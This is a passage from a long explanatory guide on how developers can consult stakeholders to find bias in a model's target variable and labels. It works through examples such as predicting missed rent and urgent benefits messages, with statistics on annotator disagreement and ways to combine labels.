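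Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues finalized *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) after public comments. NIST described the main change from the draft as a stronger emphasis on the social causes of bias, beyond the data and the algorithm.

The NIST framework is under revision. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a guide to the framework, lists a category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, which the revision is likely to affect. This category concerns who works on AI systems, so removing it would not prevent a company from consulting people outside it.

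### An outside assessment of consultation

A company that assesses its own consultation has a reason to be generous. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts do the assessment instead. These experts would interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to the communities the system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They would grade each stage of the work on four levels, covering both the process the team followed and its results.

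The table summarises the process grades for two of the categories.

| Level | Turning the goal into a technical problem | Engaging stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team did not deliberately consider different ways | The team engaged nobody relevant |
| Basic | It considered a few ways in little depth | It engaged some groups and used some of their feedback |
| Intermediate | It considered enough ways in some depth | It engaged most groups and used most of their useful feedback |
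| Industry-leading | It considered enough ways in great depth and did preliminary work on their implications before choosing | It engaged representatives of every relevant group and gave them all an easy way to comment later |

An employer that compared sales with repeat business before choosing a target could earn a high grade in the first category. But the baseline for engagement is low. Kim and colleagues count leaders, designers and developers as stakeholders, so a team could apparently reach "Basic", which they equate with baseline expectations, by consulting only its own coworkers.

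The results row for engagement has a different problem. As printed, its top level applies when all of the stakeholders' input "has not been incorporated", presumably a slip for "has been". Even with that correction, the standard would be hard to meet when stakeholders disagree, for example if managers want to keep sales as the target and sales staff want to drop it. It would be better to grade whether the team answered each objection with a reason.

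The interview questions also give affected people little chance to criticise the target. Assessors ask designers how they turned the real-world problem into an AI problem, but they ask affected people how the model might affect them and what part they play in assessing its impact. If time permits, assessors can also ask leaders whom the leaders consulted on problem formulation and how they used the answers.

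Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One was a decommissioned tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm. The other was a system, still in testing, for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, and revised their questions in between. They also asked six experts in assurance, auditing or governance to comment on the framework.

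The interviews uncovered failures of consultation. A designer of the document tool said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for" because it had not adequately consulted the tool's intended users. In the housing project, a user of the system wanted to know how it affected people later but had no way to find out. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessment may be most valuable at the very start, when changes are easy to make and the people who made the decisions have not yet left.

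These trials are weak evidence about bias in the target. The researchers did not examine data, performance results or documents from either system, and they interviewed no one from the affected communities. One housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all. The researchers present the results as exploratory and did not test whether an assessment leads a team to choose a better target.

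It is also uncertain who would volunteer for such an assessment. One of the experts, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it. Part of the research funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services and would benefit if organisations agreed to such assessments.

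## How are expectations tested before a model is built?

Before developers build a model, there are no outputs to judge, so a consultation has to test what the developers expect the model to output. This is easier if they write their expectations down as a prediction. For example, a city housing office might want a model to find tenants who need help before they lose their homes. If the office describes its aim as "supporting tenants in need", nobody is likely to object, because the phrase is compatible with almost any result. The developers could instead write that tenants in serious hardship usually miss a rent payment, and that those who pay on time are rarely in hardship. A tenant who borrows every month to pay her rent can see that this leaves her out, and the office can find out how many others borrow to pay theirs.

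*Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum and the software company Immuta, advises developers to start every machine-learning project with a written statement of its objectives and assumptions, the main outcomes the team wants and the main ones it wants to avoid. The team should then circulate the statement among all key stakeholders. Data scientists might describe the outcomes they want, and lawyers might add outcomes that could make the organisation liable. The housing office could list as an undesired outcome that most of the help goes to people who simply forgot to pay.

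Burt and colleagues also borrow "effective challenge" from the US Federal Reserve, a practice in which people other than the developers question a model throughout its life. A separate group of data scientists and lawyers reviews the assumptions, and further reviews follow at least every six months. But the five roles Burt and colleagues describe are all jobs within an organisation, so the housing office could fill them all without including a tenant. Their checklist has a question about alternative models but none about alternative targets.

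In its project toolkit, UNICEF recommends that stakeholders discuss in advance what will happen if they don't like the results. The discussion can reveal people's biases and stop a project "where you already know there's only one acceptable result".

A written statement also makes later changes visible. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* explains that a team can use its declared goals to check that its work still matches them. If CarCorp had defined a good lead in writing as one that some dealer would finance, the switch to credit scores above 500 would have been harder to overlook.

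### Asking a panel to criticise the plan

The Diverse Voices method, from the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, puts a design document in front of people who had no part in writing it. Partnership on AI describes the steps:

1. The developers identify the communities that the technology will affect most.
2. They give priority to those whom developers are least likely to consult.
3. They convene a panel of "experiential experts", people who know the community's situation from living in it.
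4. The panel comments on the document in a structured discussion.
5. The developers revise the document.
6. They ask the panellists whether the revision reflects their views accurately.

The method produces a revised document and a check on whether the developers understood the criticism. It needs a separate panel for each community, and the developers have to go back to the panellists after the meeting. This return visit catches misunderstandings, such as a note that tenants "struggle to budget" when the tenants said that their wages arrive after the rent is due. The developers can still reject the criticism, and the panel cannot easily question a target variable that the document omits.

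### Drawing the causes of a problem

Community-based system dynamics can begin before anyone has written a plan. Participants draw what they believe causes a problem, and the developers use the drawing to decide what, if anything, a model should predict. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend this method in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) because the choice of what to predict depends on beliefs about causes that developers seldom state. In the health-cost case, the developers assumed that only patients' needs affected spending on their care.

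Participants usually start with a causal loop diagram. An arrow with a plus sign means that, other things being equal, an increase in one thing leads to an increase in another, while a minus sign means it leads to a decrease. In a lending example, payments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. A higher score brings the group more loans, which gives it more borrowers.

Suppose participants add that more borrowers make more payments but also default more often. The diagram then contains two loops, and multiplying the signs along each one shows how it behaves:

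borrowers → payments → credit score → loans → borrowers: (+)(+)(+)(+) = +

borrowers → defaults → credit score → loans → borrowers: (+)(−)(+)(+) = −

A positive loop reinforces a change, so growth in borrowing leads to more growth. A negative loop counteracts it. To find out which loop dominates, participants need quantities, which they put into a stock and flow diagram. The number of borrowers is a stock, and the processes that add to it or reduce it are flows:

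borrowers next year = borrowers now + new loans − loans paid off − defaults

With 1,000 borrowers, 200 new loans, 150 loans paid off and 30 defaults, there would be 1,020 borrowers the next year. A computer can repeat the calculation over many years while the credit score changes the number of new loans.

Stock and flow diagrams also contain clouds, which mark the boundary of the model. In the lending example, people who default flow into a cloud because the developers assume they no longer affect the system. A participant who has defaulted might object that she now borrows from her sister, who has fallen behind on her own loan as a result. The developers would then have to extend the model or explain why they left this effect out.

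This method requires more of participants than a panel does. Martin and colleagues want them to learn to build such models themselves rather than only supply information. This takes training and skilled facilitators. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) adds that participants should learn to define and negotiate what fairness means in their situation.

Researchers have used the method in work on child health, food supply and mental health, but Martin and colleagues report no trial on a machine-learning project. They think equitable participation by African American patients would probably have prevented the bias in the health-cost algorithm. This is plausible, since a patient who can't get time off for appointments knows that illness does not always lead to spending, but nobody has tested the claim. A simulation only shows what would happen if the participants were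 right about the causes, so it cannot confirm their diagram.

### Deciding whether to build a model

People who have drawn a diagram of a problem's causes may conclude that it doesn't need a model. For example, if tenants pay rent late because their wages arrive a week after it is due, the housing office could change the due date.

*SAF* (Curto and Comim, 2023) makes this option part of its process, the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness. At step 0, the development team studies the setting and the system's likely effects, identifies the people affected and seeks their agreement on what fairness requires. Stakeholders must feel able to conclude that the system is unnecessary, in which case nobody should develop it. In the next eight steps, the team documents users' needs, justifies how it ranks them and invites stakeholders to design sessions. It also checks which of its data are proxies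 and tests for the risks it has identified. After launch, it publishes measures of the system's effects, and it repeats the process whenever it revises the system.

Stakeholders can stop the project, which gives them more power than consultation would. The process produces a series of agreements that the organisation can publish along with the compromises behind them. Curto and Comim acknowledge that gathering information, reflecting and deciding can become an enormous task for everyone involved, and that companies may see it as an overhead. They had not tested the process when they published it, and they recommend starting with a pilot project.

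They also limit what stakeholders can agree to. Although they argue that no single interpretation of fairness suits every system, they require every system to meet at least demographic parity, meaning that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates. If hardship is twice as common among one group of tenants as another, equal rates of help would leave more of the first group's need unmet, so the tenants might reasonably prefer a different rule.

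The Situate AI Guidebook leaves the decision with public agencies but gives their staff questions to discuss first. Researchers developed it in 2022 and 2023 with 7 agency leaders, 7 developers and analysts, 7 frontline workers and 11 community advocates. One question is what evidence the agency has that the problem exists and that technology might solve it. Participants also wanted agencies to discuss how they weigh false alarms against missed cases, given how each mistake affects people. The researchers avoided yes-or-no questions so that staff would not treat the discussion as a form to complete. After the discussion, staff write a recommendation with their reasons and evidence.

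The guidebook mainly requires staff time from an agency, and the researchers designed it to fit into existing meetings. However, this version is for agency employees, so the advocates who helped write the questions would not normally help answer them. The researchers checked the questions by asking later participants what was missing or confusing. This is evidence that people find the questions relevant, but it does not show that agencies make better decisions with them.

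A discussion about a proposed tool can still make the tool seem like the natural choice. *To AI or Not to AI* (2025), a guide for public agencies from the Center for Democracy & Technology, starts with the problem instead. An agency identifies priority problems for itself and the public, considers possible solutions, evaluates whether AI is viable, compares it with the alternatives, and then explains its decision to the public.

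#### Required and expected performance

To judge whether a model is viable, a team can compare how well the model would have to perform with how well it probably will. *AI Mismatches* (2025) presents seven grids for making this judgment, developed from 774 examples of AI, including 261 cases of harm. One grid compares required with expected performance. The others cover the severity of errors, differences between groups, the quality of the data, factors missing from the data, users' tolerance of errors, and how easily people can detect and correct them.

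The researchers illustrate the grids with two models in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that use similar administrative records. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, to help hotline staff decide whether to investigate a report. Hello Baby predicts whether a newborn will enter foster care by age three, and the county uses it to offer families voluntary support. If each model wrongly flagged 400 families, Hello Baby would lead to 400 unnecessary offers of help, while the screening tool could lead to up to 400 unnecessary investigations. Moderate performance is therefore enough for Hello Baby but not for the screening tool.

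The researchers use "performance" to mean how well a model does the job people need done. Hotline staff need to know whether a child is safe now, so even a perfect prediction of foster care two years ahead would not fully meet that need.

The same comparison works for language models. At Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, experts could choose the best three of ten generated sentences, so moderate quality was enough. The owner of the news site Gizmodo designed a system to publish generated articles without human review, so the articles needed to be much better than the system could produce.

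The grids take little effort to use, but a team has to estimate a model's performance before building it. The researchers left "moderate" and "excellent" without exact definitions so that teams could interpret them for their own setting. Enthusiastic developers could therefore place their idea in a safe part of every grid. The researchers also demonstrated the grids on systems whose failures they already knew. They argue that the county could have foreseen the screening tool's problems. A fairer test would be to have people rate new proposals and then compare their ratings with what happened.

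### Anticipating harms with invented scenarios

To rate how severe errors are, a team needs to know how they would affect people. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) propose a systematic way to collect judgements about these effects before a system exists, and they tried it for hiring and disease diagnosis.

The researchers first asked the language model GPT-4 to list the stakeholders in a hiring system, after showing it a list for a bank's loan system. It named 13, including hiring managers, current employees and labour unions. To keep the survey manageable, the researchers kept only applicants, marginalized groups of applicants, the developer and the company. This excluded the managers and employees, who might know the most about how a firm's past records misrepresent people. For diagnosis, they kept patients, marginalized groups of patients, the developer and the healthcare institution.

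They then used ChatGPT to write vignettes, which are short invented scenarios. For each field, they had one scenario for each of five types of bias:

- representation bias, from data that leave out part of the population
- measurement bias, from poor proxies
- algorithmic bias, here from a model that is too simple
- evaluation bias, from testing on an unrepresentative group
- deployment bias, from using a system for something it was not designed to do

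Combining every scenario with every stakeholder gave 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 vignettes. In one, a company uses a system to screen applicants for a sales job. The system was trained mostly on men from elite universities who worked in city branches, and it often rejects qualified people from other backgrounds. The respondent imagines being an applicant and chooses up to two likely harms from a list that includes lost opportunities, extra work and loss of control.

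The respondents were 251 students at two European universities, most of them in technical subjects. They attended a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, and each answered questions about two vignettes. ChatGPT also answered every questionnaire, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. If C(h) of the N respondents to a vignette chose harm h, that harm entered the results when

C(h) ÷ N ≥ 0.5

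When no harm reached half, the researchers kept the most popular one and any that were nearly as popular. The results form an "ethical matrix", with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each type of bias. The table gives the most common answers for patients and applicants.

| Type of bias | Patients | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Worse health or well-being (60%) | Lost opportunity (58%) |
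| Measurement | Worse health or well-being (63%) | Lost opportunity (72%) |
| Algorithmic | Worse health or well-being (80%) | Lost service or benefit (47%) |
| Evaluation | Worse health or well-being, and lost opportunity (56% each) | Lost opportunity (72%) |
| Deployment | Worse health or well-being (47%) | Lost opportunity (44%) |

These answers depend more on the field than on the type of bias, and a developer could have guessed most of them. The answers about groups are more informative. When a diagnostic system relied on a poor proxy, 79 percent of respondents expected it to stereotype marginalized patients, and 63 percent expected it to keep them from defining their own identity.

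Tantalaki and colleagues also tested whether the harms people chose differed by type of bias. They ran eight tests, one for each stakeholder in each field, and treated p-values below 0.10 as significant. Five results met this threshold, but four had p-values between 0.07 and 0.10. Only the result for marginalized patients, with a p-value of 0.001, would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests.

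The five tables that passed contained 205 combinations of bias and answer, and the researchers reported 23 that respondents had chosen unusually often. About 10 of the 205 would meet their threshold by chance even if the type of bias made no difference. One of the 23, a link between deployment bias in hiring and "technology-facilitated violence", was based on a single answer out of 18. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents chose this harm when the scenario contained no violence, and they present the associations as exploratory.

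Using one scenario for each bias also makes the results hard to interpret. In the medical example of deployment bias, clinics let a chatbot decide who should receive therapy, and 42 percent of respondents expected patients to feel alienated. These respondents may have been reacting to the chatbot itself, not to its use outside its intended role.

ECHO is inexpensive and quickly gives a team a list of possible harms to investigate. But the students were mostly imagining other people's situations, and they learned from the vignettes what was wrong with each system. Developers who have chosen a bad proxy usually don't know it, so they could not write a vignette about it.

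### A session about missed rent

The housing office has 10,000 tenants. Its developers plan to predict who will miss a rent payment in the next six months, so staff can offer those tenants help. They invite eight tenants, a debt adviser and a rent officer to a two-hour session. They include some tenants who have never missed a payment, because a group recruited from the list of people in arrears would probably have found little wrong with the plan.

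A developer reads out the prediction that tenants who pay on time are rarely in serious hardship. One tenant replies that she has paid on time for six years, but has been borrowing to do it since her hours were cut. She can be late with other bills, but she fears her children would lose their home if she were late with the rent. The debt adviser says many of her clients do the same, especially parents and people who have been evicted before. The rent officer adds that some tenants who miss payments are only waiting for their wages.

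The developers ask both sides for a number. They themselves expect no more than 2 percent of the tenants who pay on time to be in serious hardship, while the adviser and the tenants expect about 20 percent. The team writes this record:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Missed rent identifies most tenants in serious hardship |
| Objection | Many tenants borrow or go without essentials to avoid missing rent |
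| Test | An advice charity surveys 200 randomly chosen tenants who paid on time and 200 who missed a payment |
| Definition for the test | In the past three months, the tenant has borrowed money or gone without food or heating because of a lack of money |
| Decision rule | If 10 or more of the 200 who paid on time meet the definition, the office will not use missed rent as the target |

The charity conducts the survey because tenants may not want to tell their landlord about their debts. It gives the office only the totals.

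The threshold is only ten out of 200 because far more tenants pay on time than miss a payment. Suppose 9,000 tenants pay on time and 1,000 miss a payment, 600 of whom are in serious hardship. If the developers are right about the 9,000, another 180 are in hardship, and missed rent identifies 600 of 780 people, or 77 percent. If the tenants are right, another 1,800 are in hardship, and it identifies only 600 of 2,400, or 25 percent. At the threshold of 5 percent, another 450 are in hardship, and it identifies 600 of 1,050, or 57 percent.

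The sample is large enough to distinguish the two predictions. The developers' figure implies about 4 tenants in hardship among the 200 who paid on time, and the tenants' figure implies about 40. If the true rate were 2 percent, the chance of finding 10 or more would be below 1 percent.

Before the survey begins, the debt adviser asks what the office will do if the tenants are right. The manager admits that she would probably build the model anyway, because missed payments are the only sign of hardship in the office's records. In that case the survey would waste money and the tenants' time. She agrees that, rather than build the model, the office would offer every tenant a check of the benefits they could claim, which needs no prediction.

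One disagreement remains, about a tenant whose parents lend her the rent without interest. She meets the definition, but the rent officer does not think she needs the office's help. The survey can count tenants like her, but the office has to decide whether the program is for them. If the program is meant only to prevent evictions, she may be at little risk while her parents can afford to help. If it is meant to relieve hardship, the office would need a good reason to wait until their money runs out. The manager adds the question to the record and promises the tenants an answer, with reasons, before the survey results arrive, so that the office cannot choose whichever definition favours its original plan.

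## How are developers' expected outputs compared with stakeholders' judgements?

People can accept a written plan and still disagree about particular cases. Everyone at a benefits office may agree that a model should pick out urgent messages, for example, until someone asks whether a broken wheelchair is urgent. Developers can bring out such disagreements by asking stakeholders to judge the same cases as they do:

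1. The developers gather a set of cases that includes hard ones.
2. Developers and stakeholders separately record the right output for each case, without seeing each other's answers or the model's.
3. Everyone gives a short reason for each answer.
4. The developers compare the answers group by group.

A random sample consists mostly of easy cases, so developers have to add hard ones. Stakeholders should supply some of these, because developers can pick only cases they already recognize as hard. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, took this approach to look for language model answers that harm disabled people. They held workshops with more than 100 disabled people, and then disability experts and specialists in probing models for failures wrote 175 prompts. Many were ordinary questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. An answer that tells the person to touch the hot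 pan is dangerous, though it contains nothing rude or illegal.

Four annotators with disabilities then judged 525 answers without knowing which model had written each one. Two annotators judged each answer. About one in seven of the ordinary prompts led to a harmful answer. Two automatic filters for offensive content caught only 1 and 2 percent of the answers the annotators considered harmful. The researchers were among the annotators, so some of the people who defined the harms also judged which answers contained them.

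Hiding the answers matters because people tend to adopt a confident suggestion, as the practitioners in Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial did when the AI agent gave them one. The reasons later help the developers work out why two people disagreed.

### An example with 200 messages

Suppose a benefits office wants a model to pick out messages that need an urgent reply. Five developers, five caseworkers and five disabled claimants each read the same 200 past messages, with names removed. Each group's answer for a message is the one most of its members gave. The developers mark 60 messages as urgent, the caseworkers 58 and the claimants 90.

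| Compared with the developers | Caseworkers | Disabled claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups say urgent | 54 | 55 |
| Only the developers say urgent | 6 | 5 |
| Only the other group says urgent | 4 | 35 |
| Neither group says urgent | 136 | 105 |
| Total agreement | 190 | 160 |

Two groups would agree on many messages even if they answered at random, since most messages are not urgent. Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this:

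κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the groups agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each group says "urgent". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The developers say "urgent" 30 percent of the time and the caseworkers 29 percent, so for these two groups

pₑ = 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.70 × 0.71 = 0.584
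κ = (0.95 − 0.584) ÷ (1 − 0.584) ≈ 0.88

The claimants say "urgent" 45 percent of the time, which gives

pₑ = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52
κ = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A model that reproduced the developers' labels perfectly would miss 35 of the 90 messages (39 percent) that the claimants consider urgent. A developer who reported only the average of the two kappas might still conclude that the labels were sound, because the average is 0.73, which counts as substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb.

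Even the separate kappa of 0.58 does not show this. If the 40 disagreements had split evenly, 20 in each direction, the claimants would have marked 60 messages and kappa would have been about 0.52. Kappa is therefore higher for the one-sided split, although that split is the stronger sign of a biased expected outcome. Developers should report the number of disagreements in each direction, 35 and 5, alongside any summary statistic.

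The comparison should also break the disagreements down by type of message. If claimants marked 20 extra messages about broken equipment and developers marked 20 extra messages from angry people, the totals would be equal and would hide the disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) demonstrates the problem with two simulated comments. Men and women disagree about which comment is toxic, but pooling the ratings across both comments makes it look as if each gender is merely divided within itself.

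The result also depends on how the office chose its messages. Suppose it drew 120 at random and picked the other 80 because they looked difficult. If 6 of the 40 disagreements are among the random messages, the office should expect claimants to disagree with the developers on 5 percent of its ordinary mail, not the 20 percent found across all 200 messages.

### What research on labels has found

Disagreements in real comparisons can be just as one-sided, though not always in the same direction. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 people in the United States to judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and compared the majority's answers with those of in-house safety experts. The two differed on 34 percent of the conversations. Only the experts said "unsafe" for 30 percent, and only the majority did for 4 percent.

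In this case the company's experts were stricter than the public, but *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites an earlier study in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both had received training. Developers therefore can't predict which group will be stricter.

Until recently, most researchers treated such disagreements as errors and settled them by majority vote. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran published an influential alternative in 2022. According to Aroyo and colleagues, the method modelled each annotator separately within one shared network and improved results on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works and finds that researchers increasingly try to predict the disagreement itself.

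The most extensive recent evidence concerns culture. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched more than a thousand candidates for safety data sets that recorded both where annotators came from and their demographics, and found only eight. In six of the eight, an annotator's cultural region helped to predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for age, gender and, where recorded, ethnicity.

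The researchers then sorted countries into four groups by their values, such as how traditional or secular they are. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe, so that leaving out that group would change the label to "safe". In one example, all five annotators from one group objected to an angry comment about the Catholic Church, but none of the eight from another did. In most of the data sets they could test, roughly 10 percent of items were sensitive. When they applied a stricter probability threshold, the overall figure fell to about 3 percent. Both figures are rough because some groups had only three annotators for an item.

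Culture explained only about 5 percent of the variance between individuals on average. Xu and Jurgens likewise warn that a person's group does not reliably predict their answers, and that demographic groups may not differ consistently on some tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar. The benefits office has more reason to compare disabled claimants with developers than left-handed claimants with right-handed ones, because disabled claimants and developers know different things about losing care.

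Some developers may hope to have a language model imitate the missing groups. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models at this and found them unreliable. Two that they trained to find culturally sensitive items did somewhat better. The better one scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that combines the share of sensitive items a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. But calling every item sensitive would have scored about 0.67. All the models were small, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models now available.

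### Separating carelessness, unclear instructions and real differences

Mistakes are one of several possible explanations for the 35 messages that only the claimants marked. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25 percent of the time.

Careless answers can produce a one-sided result. The developers marked 140 messages as not urgent and only 60 as urgent, so random mistakes by the claimants would mostly fall among the 140. If the claimants shared the developers' standards but got 20 percent of the messages wrong at random, there would be about 40 disagreements, with about 28 messages marked urgent only by the claimants and 12 only by the developers. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 5 would occur about 1 percent of the time. Carelessness therefore probably does not explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some of it.

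Developers can check for carelessness by repeating some cases later. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed an unusually thorough check of this kind in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers and reasons without knowing whose were whose. An earlier answer was probably a slip if the annotator who gave it now rejected it, and more likely a considered view if they still defended it.

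Annotators' odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous pairs as on other pairs, but their odds of later rejecting their own answers were about a third lower. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from careful but differing interpretations. The ninefold figure is inflated because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs partly from the annotators' own disagreements. The evidence is also weak because there were only four annotators.

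Other evidence suggests that mistakes are the smaller part of the problem. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports disagreement in more than 30 percent of the examples in two data sets of people's preferences about chatbot answers, and attributes fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to error.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical method for data without repeated answers. The method assumes that each group has one true answer for each item, and that an annotator either gives that answer or responds carelessly. It then estimates each group's answers and each annotator's reliability together. In simulations with a minority of 20 percent, it recovered most of the minority's answers, while older methods lost more of them as the groups disagreed more often. On real data, it improved predictions of how polite people found a text but not of how offensive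 they found it.

The assumption of one true answer per group is a serious limitation, because a blind claimant who disagrees with four wheelchair users could look careless even if she is the only one who noticed that a letter was unreadable. Smaller groups also need more labels per item. In the simulations, five were enough for 92 percent accuracy when the group made up 30 percent of annotators, but a group of 10 percent would have needed more than 15.

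Cruder filters can also exclude honest answers. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 annotators for poor work, including people who answered suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. This is sensible, but someone who marks nearly every message as urgent may sincerely think the office replies too slowly, so developers should read people's reasons before discarding their answers.

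Asking people for their reasons is also the best way to find unclear instructions. In the example, the developers took "urgent" to mean that the sender needs a reply today, while some claimants took it to mean that the sender can't wait the usual ten days for a reply. The developers can rewrite the instruction, ask both groups to judge the disputed messages again, and see which disagreements remain.

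Suppose the office does all this and sorts the 35 messages as follows:

| Explanation | Messages | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 3 | The claimants reverse their answers when they see the messages again |
| Unclear instructions | 8 | The claimants withdraw "urgent" once it means "needs a reply today" |
| Different beliefs about facts | 15 | The claimants say that home care stops within a day of a missed payment, while the developers thought agencies would wait |
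| Different values | 9 | Everyone agrees that the sender is frightened but in no danger, and they disagree about whether that is urgent |

The office can check the 15 factual disagreements against its records of when care stopped. For the remaining nine, it has to decide how much weight to give distress.

### Combining views that still differ

A model usually has to give one answer even when people disagree. The simplest rule is a majority vote, which assumes that every vote should count equally, regardless of who has most at stake. In practice, the largest group in the data usually decides the answer. If the developers, caseworkers and claimants had one vote each in the original comparison, at most four of the claimants' 35 messages would count as urgent, because the caseworkers marked only four messages as urgent that the developers had not.

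Majority labels can also make a model look better than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a test on toxic comments in which a model scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.73 once the researchers took the views of minorities into account.

Jury learning makes the choice of voters explicit. The software learns to predict how each annotator in a data set would label a new item. A developer then decides the makeup of the jury, such as six men and six women. The software draws many juries of that kind and combines their predicted votes. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators gave non-White people a share of seats 2.9 times their share of the annotators in the original data. The new juries changed 14 percent of the classifications.

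The choice of seats can decide the result. Suppose 80 percent of claimants and 20 percent of caseworkers would call a message about a broken hoist urgent. On average, a jury of twelve with c claimants and 12 − c caseworkers would cast this many votes for "urgent":

0.8c + 0.2(12 − c) = 2.4 + 0.6c

The average is 5.4 votes with five claimants, so the message waits, but 6.6 with seven, so it goes to the front of the queue. Jury learning therefore assumes that whoever allocates the seats has the right to decide whose view counts. It also assumes that the software can predict people's votes, since no claimant reads the new message. Gordon and colleagues' model was off by an average of 0.62 points when it predicted individual jurors' ratings, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

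Developers can instead give each group its own output. This assumes that each group should have authority over its own cases and that its members broadly agree. It works for a filter for offensive comments, because two readers can use different settings. It works less well for a queue, where moving one person forward makes another wait longer. Groups with little data may get no output. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) models four racial groups and leaves out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander annotators because they supplied too few labels.

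The remaining option is to have another person decide disputed cases, but the results then depend on who that person is. In the *DisaBench* study, the two annotators disagreed on 143 of the 525 answers. Kim and colleagues referred these to a fifth person, who knew how to probe models for failures but had no lived experience of disability. This person judged 57 harmful and 86 safe, and noticed fewer of the subtle harms than annotators with relevant experience did.

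The choice of rule greatly affected the study's results. Both annotators called 67 answers harmful, or 13 percent of the total. Adding the 57 that the fifth person judged harmful raises the rate to 24 percent. If one annotator's objection had been enough, the rate would have been 40 percent.

No statistic can show which of these rates is right, because each rule reflects a judgement about whose objection should count. In *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) argue that people with different standpoints should negotiate such conflicts instead of leaving them to developers. At the least, developers should choose the rule before they see the result it gives.

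### Choosing a correction and checking it

The right correction depends on why people disagreed.

| Correction | Finding that would justify it | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine the label | The labelling instructions leave out something that evidence shows to be important | New people label new cases, and the one-sided disagreement shrinks |
| Replace or combine targets | The recorded outcome misrepresents the construct, even when the records are accurate | The new target matches a separate measure of the construct in every group |
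| Move a threshold | People accept the labels but disagree about which mistakes are worse | Missed cases and false alarms change by the intended amount in each group |
| Restrict the use | The problem is confined to cases that staff can recognize | Those cases reach a person, who deals with them in time |
| Abandon the model | No available target suits the purpose, or the purpose itself is unjustified | Whatever replaces the model serves people at least as well |

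If the office's records confirm that care stops within a day of a missed payment, the office should redefine "urgent" to include messages about such payments. It would then have to relabel the training messages and retrain the model. Lowering the threshold would not be enough, because a model trained on the old labels might give these messages only a 3 percent chance of being urgent, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch much of the routine mail.

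Changing the threshold is the right fix when the predictions are sound but people weigh mistakes differently. Suppose the office treats a missed urgent message and an unnecessary quick reply as equally bad, and the claimants persuade it that the missed message is four times as bad. Under the formula used for the child-welfare hotline, the threshold would fall from 50 to 20 percent. Staff would then answer more messages quickly, so the office should check that it has enough people.

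If the office had trained the model on which messages staff answered first in the past, it would need a different target. Clearer labelling instructions can't help, because the records show what staff did, not what claimants needed. The office might use records of whether a delay led to harm instead of past reply times, or combine several outcomes, as the makers of the health-cost algorithm did with health and cost.

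If the office cannot tell from the records how quickly care stops, it could restrict the model to other messages and have a caseworker read every message about care. It would have to test whether it can reliably pick out the messages about care, since a claimant may write only that "Maria isn't coming any more", without mentioning care. If the claimants show that urgency depends mainly on facts missing from the messages, such as whether the sender lives alone, the office may have to abandon the model.

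The office should check a redefined label with a new panel of people as well as new messages. The original claimants have discussed their reasons with the developers, so the two groups may now agree more with each other than with anyone else. The office should also compare the retrained model's outputs with the new panel's answers, because the model may not have learned the better labels.

Agreement on labels is only an early sign of success. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue for judging a model by its effects in use, compared with what the organisation did before. They also want developers to test models on cases from a later period, because using a model changes the cases that follow. For example, claimants might learn that the word "carer" gets a quicker reply.

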